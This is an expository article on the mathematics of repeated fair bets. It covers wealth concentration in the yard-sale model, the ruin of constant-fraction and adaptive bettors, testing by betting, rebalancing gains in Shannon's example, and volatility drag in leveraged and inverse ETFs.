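With many customers, where the money goes depends on how long they play. Suppose a million people bring 100 each, a total of 100 million. After 100 rounds, the crowd is large enough that its mean wealth is still close to 100, so the bank has gained or lost only around 1% of the money. Nearly all the losers' money has gone through the bank to the 14% who are ahead. After 1,000 rounds, a million people are too few to keep the mean reliably near 100. The bank will most likely have kept more than 80 million, but there is a little under a 1% chance that someone has tossed at least 590 heads. The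 bank then owes that person at least 960 million, almost ten times what the whole crowd brought in.

### Fair trades in a closed group

The assumption that the bank has unlimited funds is unrealistic. We can drop it by having people bet against each other with a fixed total amount of money.

Anirban Chakraborti published a model of this kind in 2002, in *Distributions of money in model markets of economy*. Two randomly chosen traders each put up as much money as the poorer one has, then split the pot at random. In simulations with 1,000 traders and a total of 1,000 units of money, more than 99% of the traders had nothing after 15 million trades. The model is now called the yard-sale model because, according to Scientific American, it has some features of real one-to-one transactions.

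Most later versions put only part of the poorer trader's wealth at stake. Börgers and Greengard (2023) describe the rule in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*. Two people chosen at random toss a fair coin, and the loser pays the winner a fraction of the poorer person's wealth. If the fraction is always 20%, the poorer person makes the same bet as the bettor in the running example. The bet is fair to both people and they risk the same amount of money, but that amount is a smaller fraction of the richer person's wealth.

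Even so, one person almost surely ends up with everything in the limit. Each person's chance of being that person equals their share of the money at the start. If 1,000 people start with 100 each, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one whose wealth tends to 100,000.

Börgers and Greengard credit Chorro with a short proof based on martingales. Each person's expected wealth stays constant and their wealth can't be negative, so it approaches a limit. If two people both kept some money in the limit, they would go on trading, and each trade would move a fixed fraction of the poorer one's money, so neither person's wealth could settle. At most one person can therefore keep anything, and since the total never changes, that person ends up with all of it.

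In a closed group, a person's probability of ending up with everything equals their starting share of the wealth. Nobody can own more than the total, so the average can't depend on increasingly rare, huge fortunes, as it does for a lone bettor. The limit and expectation can therefore be swapped, which makes a person's expected final share equal to their starting share. Since the final share is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of ending up with everything.

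Börgers and Greengard give another proof that shows more directly how the money concentrates. They measure concentration by squaring each person's share of the total and adding up the squares. The result is small when many people have similar amounts, and 1 when one person has everything. Suppose two people have shares x and y, and an amount a is at stake. The winner's share goes up by a and the loser's goes down by a. The average of (x + a)² and (x − a)² is x² + a², and the same is true of y. So each trade raises the expected sum of squares by 2a². For two people who own half each and stake a tenth of the total, the sum goes from 0.50 to 0.52.

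The sum of squares can never exceed 1, so its increases must have a finite total, which is possible only if the stakes tend to zero. Each stake is a fraction of the poorer trader's wealth, so the stakes can become negligible in every pairing only if at least one person in each pair has almost nothing. That leaves at most one person with significant wealth.

This proof also works if the coin favours the richer trader, though the trades are then no longer fair. The martingale argument still holds when people differ in the fraction they are willing to risk. Each person's chance of ending up with everything equals their starting share, however little they risk.

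Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq (2014), in *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model*, had already proved that wealth concentrates completely in a version of the model with a continuous distribution of wealth instead of a finite list of people. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has it all, and showed that fair trades never lower it and eventually push it to 1.

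Börgers and Greengard note that a wealth tax at any positive rate prevents one person from ending up with everything if the proceeds are shared equally, because each person then always has at least the latest payment. *Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies* (2025) prevents the same outcome by biasing each exchange in favour of the poorer trader. With either remedy, the rounds are no longer fair to every participant, because money moves on average from richer people to poorer ones.

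### How long before the loss shows

A bettor who has lost money after 50 rounds can't easily tell whether the staking rule or bad luck caused the loss. The earlier count of surplus heads suggested that luck can hide the rule's effect for about 4/f² rounds, and the logarithm of wealth shows how much money the bettor has lost by then.

After n rounds of betting a small fraction f of wealth, the median of log wealth has fallen by about f²n/2, and its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is about f√n. Both equal 2 at n = 4/f², so the median is then one standard deviation below the starting point. A fall of 2 in the logarithm leaves about 13.5% of the original wealth. For any small stake, the typical bettor has therefore lost more than 86% of the money by the time the loss reaches one standard deviation.

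Velegol and Bishop (2024), in *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation*, treat the logarithm of wealth like a substance in a moving liquid, which drifts with the current and also spreads out. When the drift is downward, their formula gives how long bettors at a given percentile above the median still show a profit. For a fair coin, this is 4z²/f² rounds, where f is the fraction of wealth bet each round and z is the number of standard deviations between the median and that percentile.

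| Percentile of bettors | Ahead until about round (stake 20%) | Ahead until about round (stake 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 75th | 45 | 18,200 |
| 84th | 100 | 40,000 |
| 90th | 164 | 65,700 |
| 99th | 541 | 216,500 |

With a stake of 20%, the 90th percentile peaks at a little over twice the starting wealth, around round 41, and is back at 100 by about round 164. At a stake of 1% it reaches the same height around round 16,400. (The person at the 90th percentile is usually not the same from one round to the next, so these figures don't describe any one bettor's progress.)

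With investments, the loss can take longer than a lifetime to stand out from random variation. In *Leverage efficiency*, Peters and Adamou (2017) write the growth rate observed over a limited period as a fixed rate plus noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of the period's length. They use prices from 1955 to 2017 to estimate the annual volatility of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at 15.7%. If an asset had that volatility and an expected return of zero, volatility drag would lower its median value by about 1.2% a year, but the median would take about 160 years to fall one standard deviation below its starting value.

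### The chance of being ahead at a given round

Nakata gives an upper limit on the chance of being ahead after any number of rounds, not only in the long run. The limit rests on Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. For example, if the average income in a town is 30,000, at most a tenth of residents can earn 300,000 or more.

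Applied directly to the bettor's wealth, the inequality is useless here. The mean is 100, so the chance of having at least 100 is at most 1. The square root does better. A bettor is ahead exactly when the square root of wealth is above 10, and its mean after n rounds is 10 × 0.99494ⁿ. So

chance of being ahead after n rounds ≤ 0.99494ⁿ

Nakata allows any power of wealth in place of the square root and chooses the one that gives the lowest bound. For a fair coin and a 20% stake, the best power is 0.498, which is so close to one half that the bound is the same to five decimal places.

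The bound is loose. After 100 rounds it is 60%, while the true chance is 14%. After 1,000 rounds it is 0.6%, while the true chance is about 0.07%. It guarantees a chance of at most 5% from round 591 on, but the true chance drops to about that level after roughly 270 rounds. But Nakata shows that the true chance shrinks at the same exponential rate as the bound, so no smaller number could replace 0.99494 for all n.

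The figure of 591 also appears in one of Nakata's examples, where a bettor who stakes 20% of their wealth on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has at least a 95% chance of being ahead from round 591 on. The two numbers agree because the 60% coin describes where the money is. The same formula limits both a fair-coin bettor's chance of being ahead and a 60%-coin bettor's chance of being behind.

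### The chance of ever getting rich

Many bettors who end up with almost nothing are well ahead at some point, but Ville's inequality limits how many. In a fair game where wealth can't go below zero, the chance of *ever* reaching k times the starting wealth is at most 1/k. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the inequality to work that Jean Ville published in 1939. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) explains that, in financial terms, holding a fairly priced asset can't give anyone more than an even chance of doubling their money.

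*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) sketches a short proof that a bettor making fair bets has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times the starting wealth. If the bettor stops for good on reaching that target, the bets made before stopping are still fair, so expected wealth stays constant. By Markov's inequality, the chance of having reached the target by round n is then at most 1/k. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds over an unlimited number of rounds.

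For the coin, the chance of reaching a target also has a lower limit. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 200. Wealth is below 200 before the final toss, and a win adds 20%, so the bettor stops with between 200 and 240. Bettors who never reach the target see their wealth tend to zero. Because nobody in this version of the game can have more than 240, the expected value of final wealth must still be 100. The chance of success is therefore between 100/240, or about 42%, and 50%. The same calculation for a target of 1,000 gives a chance between 8.3% and 10%.

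So at least 42% of people who stake 20% of their wealth on each toss of a fair coin would double their money at some point if they played long enough. Only about 10% have 200 or more at round 100. Most of those who reach 200 and keep betting lose it again, and almost surely all of them do if they never stop.

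## Does the loss depend on keeping the fraction constant?

The loss mostly doesn't depend on keeping the fraction constant. If a bettor varies the fraction on a fair coin, their wealth still falls toward zero unless they stop betting or cut the fraction fast enough. Staking a fixed sum of money in every round also ends in ruin, though for a different reason.

### Staking the same sum every time

If the bettor with 100 stakes 20 on every toss, whether wealth has risen or fallen, wealth follows an additive random walk with no downward drift. But the bettor goes broke as soon as tails lead heads by five.

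Whelan (2025), in *The Gambler's Ruin with Asymmetric Payoffs*, works out the chance of reaching a target before going broke. A bettor who plans to stop at 1,000 must end with either 0 or 1,000. Because the bets are fair, expected wealth at the end is still 100, so the chance of reaching 1,000 must be one in ten. In general, the chance of reaching a target is the starting wealth divided by the target. Someone who stakes 20% of current wealth has nearly the same chance of ever reaching 1,000. With no target, ruin is certain against an opponent with unlimited funds, as Whitworth argued.

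Ruin can take a long time. The expected number of rounds before the bettor goes broke or reaches the target is the starting wealth times the distance to the target, both measured in stakes, which here is 5 × 45, or 225 rounds. This number grows without limit as the target rises, so the expected time to ruin is infinite for someone who never plans to stop. Most people go broke much sooner. About half of those who stake 20 are broke by round 55, and 62% by round 100. The survivors then have about 260 on average, which keeps the overall mean at 100.

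With a stake of 1 instead of 20, it takes about 22,000 rounds for half the bettors to go broke. For either stake, bettors who start with the same stake but keep the fraction constant have a median wealth of about 33 by the time half the fixed-stake bettors are broke. None of the constant-fraction bettors is broke, but most have lost a lot.

Whelan's main interest is in bets that win K times the stake with probability 1/(K + 1), which are fair but uneven. A win can now carry the bettor past the target, by up to K − 1 stakes. Since the expected final wealth can't change, the chance of success has to be a little lower to make up for these larger wins. With a starting wealth of n stakes and a target of T, Whelan puts it between n/(T + (K − 1)/2) and n/T. (The lower figure assumes that small overshoots are at least as likely as large ones, which can fail when K is close to T.)

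The difference is usually small, but it matters to someone already near the target. A gambler with about 140 stakes and a target of 150 has about a 7% chance of ruin at even odds. By Whelan's figures, the chance is about 9% when a win pays 10 times the stake, 16% when it pays 50 times and 31% when it pays 100 times.

Gamblers also reach ruin or their target much sooner with uneven bets, because the variance of each round at odds of K to 1 is K times that of a coin toss. A coin-tosser who starts with 100 stakes and aims for 400 plays 30,000 rounds on average. At 99 to 1, the average is 934. Whelan doubts that anyone would toss a coin 30,000 times, and concludes that eventual ruin is close to a theoretical curiosity for some even-odds games but a practical risk for very uneven ones.

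Betting a fixed sum means betting a fraction that changes with wealth. A stake of 20 is 2% of 1,000, 20% of 100, 50% of 40, and all of the last 20. The fixed-sum bettor is ruined because this fraction rises as the money runs out. What happens if the fraction falls instead?

### How fast the fraction has to shrink

Wang and colleagues found the exact dividing line. Let fₙ be the fraction staked in round n, chosen by any rule that uses only the results of earlier rounds. The bets are fair, independent and identically distributed, and their outcomes are bounded. Leaving aside exceptions of probability zero and histories in which the bettor stakes everything and loses, wealth tends to zero on exactly those histories where

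f₁² + f₂² + f₃² + … = ∞

On all other histories, wealth settles at some positive level.

Betting a constant fraction f adds the same f² to the sum of squared fractions in every round, so the sum is infinite. The sum is also infinite for any rule that always stakes at least some fixed fraction of wealth, such as 1%. Under such a rule, wealth tends to zero even if the bettor stakes more after wins, more after losses or according to mood, or switches between heads and tails.

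The squares come from the logarithm. By the series used earlier for volatility drag, as long as the stakes are small,

ln(Wₙ / W₀) ≈ (f₁X₁ + … + fₙXₙ) − ½(f₁²X₁² + … + fₙ²Xₙ²)

For the coin, every X² is 1, so the second bracket equals V, the sum of the squared fractions so far, and lowers the logarithm by V/2. The first bracket averages zero and has variance V when the fractions are set in advance, so luck typically moves the logarithm by about √V in either direction. Both effects stay finite and some wealth remains if V levels off, but if V grows without limit, the loss of V/2 eventually outweighs the typical effect of luck, √V.

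Wang and colleagues prove the case where V is infinite using only the first bracket. Since ln(1 + y) is never more than y, the logarithm of wealth never exceeds f₁X₁ + … + fₙXₙ. When V is infinite, this sum keeps falling to new lows without limit, so wealth gets arbitrarily close to zero. Wealth in a fair game must converge, by Doob's theorem, so its limit must be zero.

Nakata proves a simpler theorem for a fair coin and fractions fixed in advance. If the squares of the fractions have a finite sum, the game stays fair even in the limit, meaning expected final wealth is still 100. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem again. When the fraction f is small, the average square root of the growth factor falls short of 1 by about f²/8, so the shortfalls have a finite sum whenever the squares do.

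In Nakata's example, the bettor stakes 1/n of their wealth in round n. The first bet is therefore all-in, and half the bettors are broke after one toss. Staking half as much, fₙ = 1/(2n), avoids this and gives stakes of 50%, 25%, 16.7%, 12.5% and so on. These fractions add up to infinity, so the bettor never effectively stops betting, but their squares add up to only about 0.41.

The loss can be calculated exactly in this case. The geometric mean of wealth is what remains when the logarithm is averaged over all histories. Each round multiplies it by √(1 − fₙ²), so in the long run it is 100 times the square root of

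(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/16) × (1 − 1/36) × …

This is Wallis's product, and its value is 2/π. The geometric mean of final wealth is therefore 100 × √(2/π), or about 80. Most of the loss comes early. The geometric mean is 86.6 after the first toss and 80.7 after ten, and all the later tosses reduce it by less than 1.

Changes in log wealth are symmetric around their average, so median final wealth is also 80. Median wealth still falls, but it levels off instead of shrinking toward zero. Mean final wealth is 100, and about 40% of these bettors end up permanently ahead.

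Stakes of 1/(2√n) also shrink, but not fast enough to prevent the loss, because their squares are 1/(4n) and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

| Fraction staked in round n | Sum of squared fractions | Median after 100 rounds | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | infinite | 13 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1/(2√n) | infinite | 51 | 29 | 16 |
| 1/(2n) | 0.41 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

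Wealth in the middle row tends to zero almost surely, but nobody would discover this by playing, because the fall in median log wealth takes about four million rounds to reach one standard deviation.

A bettor can be sure of keeping some wealth and still have an expected final wealth below the starting amount. Suppose someone starts with 100 and stakes 20% of their wealth in every round, but stops for good once it falls below 50. This bettor almost surely stops at some point, with between 40 and 50 left. The squared fractions then have a finite sum and wealth stays positive, as the criterion requires, but expected final wealth is below 50. Expected wealth after any fixed number of rounds is still 100, but more than half of it comes from the increasingly rare histories in which the bettor is still playing. Nakata's theorem doesn't apply here because the fractions depend on the results.

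### Betting as a test of fairness

If a bettor shrinks the stake on a fixed schedule and the coin turns out to be biased, the stake will be almost nothing by the time the bias is clear. It would be better to adjust the stake based on the results, betting more when there seems to be an edge and less when there doesn't. Statisticians have developed several such strategies for a purpose largely unrelated to gambling.

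That purpose is testing by betting, in which a statistician bets real or imaginary money against a hypothesis, such as that a coin is fair. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes using the factor by which the money grows to measure the evidence against the hypothesis. A factor of 5 might merit attention, and a factor of 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive. As *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) explains, a large factor is unlikely under any betting strategy if the hypothesis is true. This follows from Ville's inequality.

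One attraction is that the test doesn't need a plan for when to end. *The Language of Betting* gives the example of someone who doubts a weather forecaster, starts with $1, and each day buys some payoff, perhaps on rainfall or the temperature at ten in the morning, at the price the forecaster's probabilities imply. If the doubter has $1,000 after a year or two, this is convincing evidence against the forecaster. A second doubter could take over the $1,000 and carry on, because the factors from successive bets multiply.

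The factor is also a ratio of two probabilities. For someone who stakes 20% on heads, it is the probability of the whole sequence of tosses with the 60% coin used earlier, divided by its probability with a fair coin. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. When the coin is fair, the ratio falls toward zero as evidence against the 60% coin accumulates, and the bettor's wealth falls in proportion.

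But betting a constant fraction is a poor test of whether a coin is fair. Someone who stakes 20% of their wealth on heads each time also goes broke if the coin favours tails, or if it lands heads 53% of the time, though neither coin is fair. Wang and colleagues point out that for every constant fraction, some unfair coin also bankrupts the bettor.

### Strategies that look for an edge

The simplest adaptive strategy is named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, who studied the underlying estimate in 1981. In each round, a Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) bettor backs the side that has come up more often so far, staking a fraction of wealth equal to that side's lead divided by the round number. After seven heads and two tails, the bettor stakes 5/10, or half their wealth, on heads in round 10. If the coin has a constant bias, the fraction staked approaches the one that maximizes the growth rate.

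Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning*, give a guarantee for this strategy that holds for any sequence of tosses, even one an adversary chose. After n rounds, the KT bettor has at least 1/(2√n) of the wealth that the best constant fraction in hindsight would have produced. If 600 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the best constant fraction is 20%, which multiplies wealth by about 556 million. The KT bettor multiplies it by at least about 8.8 million without knowing the share of heads in advance.

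Waudby-Smith and Ramdas introduced GRAPA ("growth rate adaptive to the particular alternative"), an extension to bets with more than two outcomes, in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). In each round, the bettor stakes the constant fraction that would have earned the most over the rounds so far. For a coin, this is nearly the same as the KT rule.

In a universal portfolio, an idea from Thomas Cover's 1991 work on investment, the bettor divides the starting money among accounts that each bet a different constant fraction, covering the whole range, instead of choosing one fraction. The bettor never moves money between the accounts, so those with a good fraction grow and come to make up most of the total. *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (Orabona and Jun, 2021) uses the guarantees for this strategy to estimate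 an unknown average, with a margin of error that stays valid however often one looks at the data.

If there is an edge, a bettor using any of the three strategies finds it, and their wealth grows without limit. Wang and colleagues' main result is that if there is no edge, the bettor's wealth almost surely tends to zero under all three.

The universal portfolio divides the money among accounts that each bet a constant fraction, so every account with a nonzero fraction dwindles to nothing. This doesn't by itself prove that the total does too, because there are infinitely many accounts and those with fractions very close to zero dwindle very slowly. Wang and colleagues show that total wealth tends to the share the bettor put in the account with a fraction of exactly zero, which holds only cash. The usual universal portfolios spread the money smoothly over the range of fractions and put nothing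 in that account, so their total wealth tends to zero.

The KT bettor loses over time if the squares of the stakes have an infinite sum. After n fair tosses, the lead of one side is typically about √n, so the stake is about 1/√n and its square is about 1/n. The sum of 1/n over all tosses is infinite. However, the lead sometimes shrinks to nothing, and the stakes around those moments are tiny. Wang and colleagues couldn't find an existing proof that the sum is infinite despite these tiny stakes, so they wrote one.

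For a small enough δ, the squared stake in any late round n is at least δ/n with 99% probability. The total can be finite only if the share of rounds that meet this condition shrinks to zero. But their expected share is at least 99%, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it is below one half is at most 2%. The chance of a finite total is therefore also at most 2%. A smaller δ brings the 99% as close to 100% as we like and shrinks the 2% bound toward zero, so the chance of a finite total is zero.

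The KT bettor loses money on a fair coin because chance always leaves one side a little ahead, and the bettor mistakes that lead for a small edge. Wang and colleagues find that the best constant fraction in hindsight doesn't go bankrupt on a fair coin. It would turn 100 into a median of about 126 after either a thousand or a million tosses. After n tosses, the KT bettor has roughly that amount divided by 1.25√n, which gives a median of about 10 after 100 tosses, 1 after 10,000 and 0.1 after a million. This is slightly worse at first than staking a constant 20%, but the KT bettor's wealth declines far more slowly in the long run.

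### Can a good strategy avoid bankruptcy?

A bettor can avoid bankruptcy by keeping some cash. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100. Ann sets aside 30 and invests 70 in a universal portfolio, while Ben invests all 100. If the coin is fair, Ann ends up with 30 and Ben with nothing. If it is biased, Ben does better. When Ann has 1,000, made up of her 30 in cash and 970 in the portfolio, Ben has 970/0.7, or about 1,386. In the long run, Ben has about 1.43 times as much as Ann.

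Wang and colleagues call strategies like Ann's improvable, meaning that an alternative does better when there is an edge, though it loses more when there is none. They extend the idea beyond cash holdings. If a strategy never makes a bet that could take wealth to 30 or below, the bettor can borrow against those 30 and stake correspondingly more, which has the same effect as removing the cash.

Someone who keeps half their money in cash and bets the other half by GRAPA never falls below half their starting wealth. If they have an edge, their wealth still grows at the same exponential rate as if they had bet it all, though they may end up with as little as half as much. *The Language of Betting* points out that the money a statistician risks can be too little to care about, or not real at all, so the protection may not be worth it to them. A person betting their savings could reasonably see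 it differently.

Other ways of avoiding bankruptcy slow growth more when the bettor has an edge. A bettor could follow the KT rule only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. On a fair coin, the squared stakes then have a finite sum. But this bettor makes only 100 bets in 10,000 rounds, so with an edge, the logarithm of wealth after n rounds grows in proportion to √n instead of n.

It is still unknown whether every good strategy must go bankrupt on fair bets. Wang and colleagues' improvement works only on histories where the bettor could tell before each round that the next bet wouldn't take wealth below some floor. If wealth stays above the floor only by luck, they have no general way to improve the strategy.

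## Which average has to be zero?

Someone who keeps a constant fraction of their wealth in a fund loses money over time if the fund's simple returns average zero. If its log returns average zero instead, they make money over time with any fraction between 0 and 1.

Suppose fund A rises by 20% or falls by 20% each year with equal probability. Its simple returns average zero, so it is the fair coin from the running example. Fund B rises by 25% or falls by 20%, also with equal probability. Its simple returns average +2.5%, but its log returns average zero, because a 25% rise and a 20% fall cancel (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

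An investor who keeps half their wealth in fund A and half in cash that earns no interest has growth factors of 1.1 and 0.9, and loses 1% over one rise and one fall. With fund B the factors are 1.125 and 0.9, and the same investor gains 1.25%.

Fund A is a fair bet, so it loses at any fraction. With fund B, the concavity of the logarithm works in the investor's favour. Let r be the log return of an asset in one round, so that its price changes by a factor of eʳ. An investor with a fraction f in the asset then has a growth factor of 1 − f + f·eʳ. For f between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of 1 and eʳ, and the logarithm's curve lies above the straight line joining those two points. So

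ln(1 − f + f·eʳ) ≥ f·r

If the log returns average zero, the right-hand side is zero, and the growth rate on the left is positive unless the price never moves or f = 1, in which case it is zero. The inequality reverses for an investor who borrows to hold more than 100% in the asset or who bets against it, so both lose money over time.

Adding up the inequality over many rounds gives a result that holds for every price history, without averaging. If the asset's price changes by a factor of G, the investor's wealth changes by a factor of at least G to the power f. So whenever the price returns to its starting value, the investor has at least as much wealth as at the start. *Universal portfolios in continuous time* (2025) proves in continuous time that a portfolio holding any number of assets in constant proportions never does worse than their weighted geometric mean. This explains why indices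 that average share prices geometrically, such as the Value Line Geometric Index, lag behind real portfolios.

### Shannon's example

*Multilinear Superhedging of Lookback Options* (2018) retells the best-known example, which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave in a lecture at MIT. In each round, an asset's price doubles or halves with equal probability. Its log return is +0.693 or −0.693, which averages zero, but its simple return is +100% or −50%, which averages +25%.

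An investor starts with 100, puts 50 in the asset and keeps 50 in cash. If the asset doubles, the investor has 150 and moves 25 into cash, leaving 75 in each. If the asset then halves, the investor has 37.5 + 75 = 112.5. The asset is back at its starting price, but the investor is up 12.5%. The opposite order gives the same result. The growth factors are 1.5 and 0.75, and their geometric mean is √1.125, or about 1.061, so wealth grows by about 6.1% a round. After 100 rounds, median wealth is about 36,000, compared with 100 for an investor who put the whole 100 in the asset.

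For any fraction f, one doubling and one halving together multiply wealth by

(1 + f) × (1 − f/2) = 1 + f(1 − f)/2

Betting a fraction f of wealth on the fair coin leaves 1 − f² of it after one win and one loss. With an asset that either doubles or halves, wealth grows after one of each if the investor keeps any fraction between 0 and 1 in the asset, and it grows most at one half. Holding 10% or 90% gives the same gain of 4.5% per pair of rounds. An investor who borrows enough to hold 150% loses 37.5% per pair.

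A similar formula holds for other assets whose log returns average zero. Let σ² now be the variance of the log return. When returns are small, the simple return is about r + r²/2, so it averages about σ²/2. Someone who holds a fraction f earns f times that on average, and pays volatility drag of half the variance, f²σ²/2. This leaves

growth rate ≈ fσ²/2 − f²σ²/2 = f(1 − f)σ²/2

For Shannon's asset σ² is 0.480, and at f = ½ the formula gives 0.060, close to the exact 0.0589.

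The gain comes from the asset's positive average simple return. Someone fully invested earns 25% a round on average, worth 0.223 in logarithms, but volatility drag cancels all of it. Holding only half halves the average return to 12.5%, worth 0.118 in logarithms, but reduces the drag to about a quarter, 0.059, so the investor's log wealth grows by about 0.059 a round.

### Does rebalancing create the return?

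The investor in Shannon's example sells after every rise and buys after every fall, and many writers credit the profit to this trading. *Multilinear Superhedging* describes a rebalancing rule that "manufactures excess asymptotic growth" by harvesting volatility. Bouchey and colleagues ask in the title of a 2012 article, cited in *Volatility Harvesting* (2015), why diversifying and rebalancing "create" portfolio growth. *Energy, entropy, and arbitrage* (2013) gives an example in which systematic rebalancing captures a profit "from volatility" although the underlying assets have zero growth.

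Zero growth in that sense means that log returns average zero, so the average simple return is positive. We can remove that positive average to see how much the trading contributes by itself. If Shannon's asset doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3, its simple return averages zero. (*Exact Replication of the Best Rebalancing Rule in Hindsight* (2018) uses these probabilities to price derivatives on the asset.) The investor still sells after rises and buys after falls, with the same factors of 1.5 and 0.75, but the growth rate is −0.057, a loss of about 5.5% a round.

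Rebalancing is even harmful here. Someone who puts 50 in this fair asset, holds 50 in cash and never rebalances will lose the first 50 in the long run but still have the cash. The rebalancer keeps moving cash into the asset and almost surely ends up with nothing. This is expected, because constant rebalancing amounts to betting fixed fractions of wealth, as *Super-Replication of the Best Pairs Trade in Hindsight* (2018) points out.

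In Shannon's original example, rebalancing does help in the long run, but it still doesn't raise expected wealth. After two rounds, starting with 50 in the asset and 50 in cash, the possible results are:

| Moves of the asset | Rebalanced each round | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| doubles, doubles | 225 | 250 |
| doubles, halves | 112.5 | 100 |
| halves, doubles | 112.5 | 100 |
| halves, halves | 56.25 | 62.5 |
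| Mean | 126.6 | 128.1 |

Rebalancing helps when the price reverses and hurts when it keeps moving in one direction. It slightly lowers the mean because the investor sells part of an asset with a positive expected return when the holding is largest.

The long-run growth rates differ more. *Multilinear Superhedging* gives an almost sure growth rate of zero for an investor who never rebalances. As the price changes, the asset comes to make up nearly all of that investor's portfolio or almost none of it, and f(1 − f) is close to zero in either case. Rebalancing holds f at one half, where the growth rate is highest.

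Murray and Sammon (2026), in *Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance*, consider a more realistic case, a stock with a daily volatility of 2.5% in a portfolio rebalanced daily to half stock and half cash. Over a year, the swings raise the portfolio's value by about 2% compared with the square root of the stock's growth factor. But the square root alone gives less than half the stock's gain. If the stock rises by 25%, for example, the square root gives a gain of 11.8%, while half the stock's gain is 12.5%. By their formula, the rebalanced portfolio beats one that is never rebalanced unless the stock ends the year up by more than about 49% or down by more than about 33%.

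So an investor can't count on a rebalancing profit from volatility alone. *Energy, entropy, and arbitrage* calls for precise conditions under which rebalancing beats a portfolio weighted by market value. It splits the relative performance into a volatility term, a term for the distance between the portfolio's weights and the market's, and a term that depends on the rebalancing strategy.

### Two readings of one noise equation

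The same ambiguity arises in physics, where an equation with zero-mean multiplicative noise can describe either kind of asset. The equation dW = s·W·dB makes each random shock proportional to W, but W changes during the shock, so one has to choose which value to use.

Itô's convention uses the value just before the shock. As derived earlier for continuous betting, the solution is

W at time t = W₀ × exp(s·B − s²t/2)

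Stratonovich's convention uses the average of the values before and after the shock. Ordinary calculus then applies, and the solution is

W at time t = W₀ × exp(s·B)

Under Itô's convention, mean wealth stays constant and the median falls. Under Stratonovich's, the median stays constant and the mean grows like exp(s²t/2).

With Itô's convention, a 20% shock takes 100 to 120 or 80. With Stratonovich's, the 20% applies to the average of the values before and after the shock. An upward shock takes 100 to 122.2, because the average is 111.1 and 20% of that is 22.2. A downward shock takes 100 to 81.8. One rise and one fall cancel, as they do for fund B, because 1.222 times 0.818 is 1. The upward shock acts on a larger average than the downward one, so zero-mean noise can produce a positive mean return.

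Which convention fits depends on the process. Many physical disturbances change smoothly over very short times, and if we let those times shrink to zero, we generally get Stratonovich's version. A bettor has to choose the stake before the coin lands, so betting calls for Itô's. A Stratonovich equation with no drift describes the same process as an Itô equation with an upward drift of s²/2. If someone keeps a constant fraction f of their wealth in an asset that follows this process, their wealth grows at a rate of f(1 − f)s²/2, the same as in Shannon's case.

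### Leveraged and inverse funds

Leveraged exchange-traded funds let millions of people bet a constant fraction greater than 1, or less than 0, of the money they invest. Each fund aims to deliver a fixed multiple L of an index's daily return. When the index gains 1% in a day, a 2x fund gains 2% and an inverse, or −1x, fund loses 1%. Murray and Sammon (2026) explain in *The Costs and Benefits of Leveraged ETFs* that most such funds get their exposure from swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the index's return in exchange for interest and a fee.

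To keep its exposure at a constant multiple of its investors' money, the fund has to trade every day. For example, suppose a 2x fund has $50 of investors' money and $100 of exposure. If the index rises by 10%, the exposure becomes $110 and the investors have $60. The multiple has fallen to 1.83, so the fund must buy more. After a fall in the index, it must sell. An inverse fund also buys after rises, because it then has less money and must reduce its bet against the index, and it sells after falls.

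Let R be the index's simple return on one day. Expanding both logarithms to the second order shows how far the fund's log return differs from L times the index's:

ln(1 + L·R) − L·ln(1 + R) ≈ (L·R − L²R²/2) − (L·R − L·R²/2) = −L(L − 1)R²/2

Over many days the differences add up. If the index's log returns average zero and have variance σ², the fund's growth rate is about −L(L − 1)σ²/2. This is Shannon's f(1 − f)σ²/2 with L in place of f. The rate is positive for L between 0 and 1 and negative for every leveraged or inverse fund.

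Suppose the index rises from 100 to 110 and then falls back to 100, a drop of 9.09%. Without fees or interest, the funds do as follows:

| Multiple of the index | L(L − 1)/2 | After day 1 | After day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (half in cash) | −0.125 | 105 | 100.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 120 | 98.18 |
| −1 | 1 | 90 | 98.18 |
| 3 | 3 | 130 | 94.55 |
| −2 | 3 | 80 | 94.55 |

The 2x and −1x funds both lose 1.82%. The squared daily returns add up to 0.0183, so the approximation gives almost the same loss. The two funds are equally sensitive to swings in the index, although many people would expect the inverse fund, which doesn't borrow, to be safer.

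*The Lowdown on Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Products*, from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, gives an example in which an index loses 1% over a few days and a 2x product loses 4%. An index that fell 10% and then rose 10% would produce exactly these losses. The fund's factors would then be 0.8 and 1.2, the same as the bettor's in the running example. FINRA stresses that the product met its daily objective and that the loss isn't a tracking error.

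How large the drag looks depends on which average one starts from. Bongiorno, Manolakis and Mantegna (2026), in *Neural Network-Driven Volatility Drag Mitigation under Aggressive Leverage*, write the growth rate as L times the average simple return minus L²σ²/2. In Murray and Sammon's formula, which starts from the log return, an unleveraged fund has no drag at all. The formulas agree about the fund's growth, but "an index with a zero average return" means something different in each. For an index with an annual volatility of 20%, the growth rates without costs are roughly:

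| Multiple | If simple returns average zero | If log returns average zero |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8% a year | −12% a year |
| −1 | −2% | −4% |
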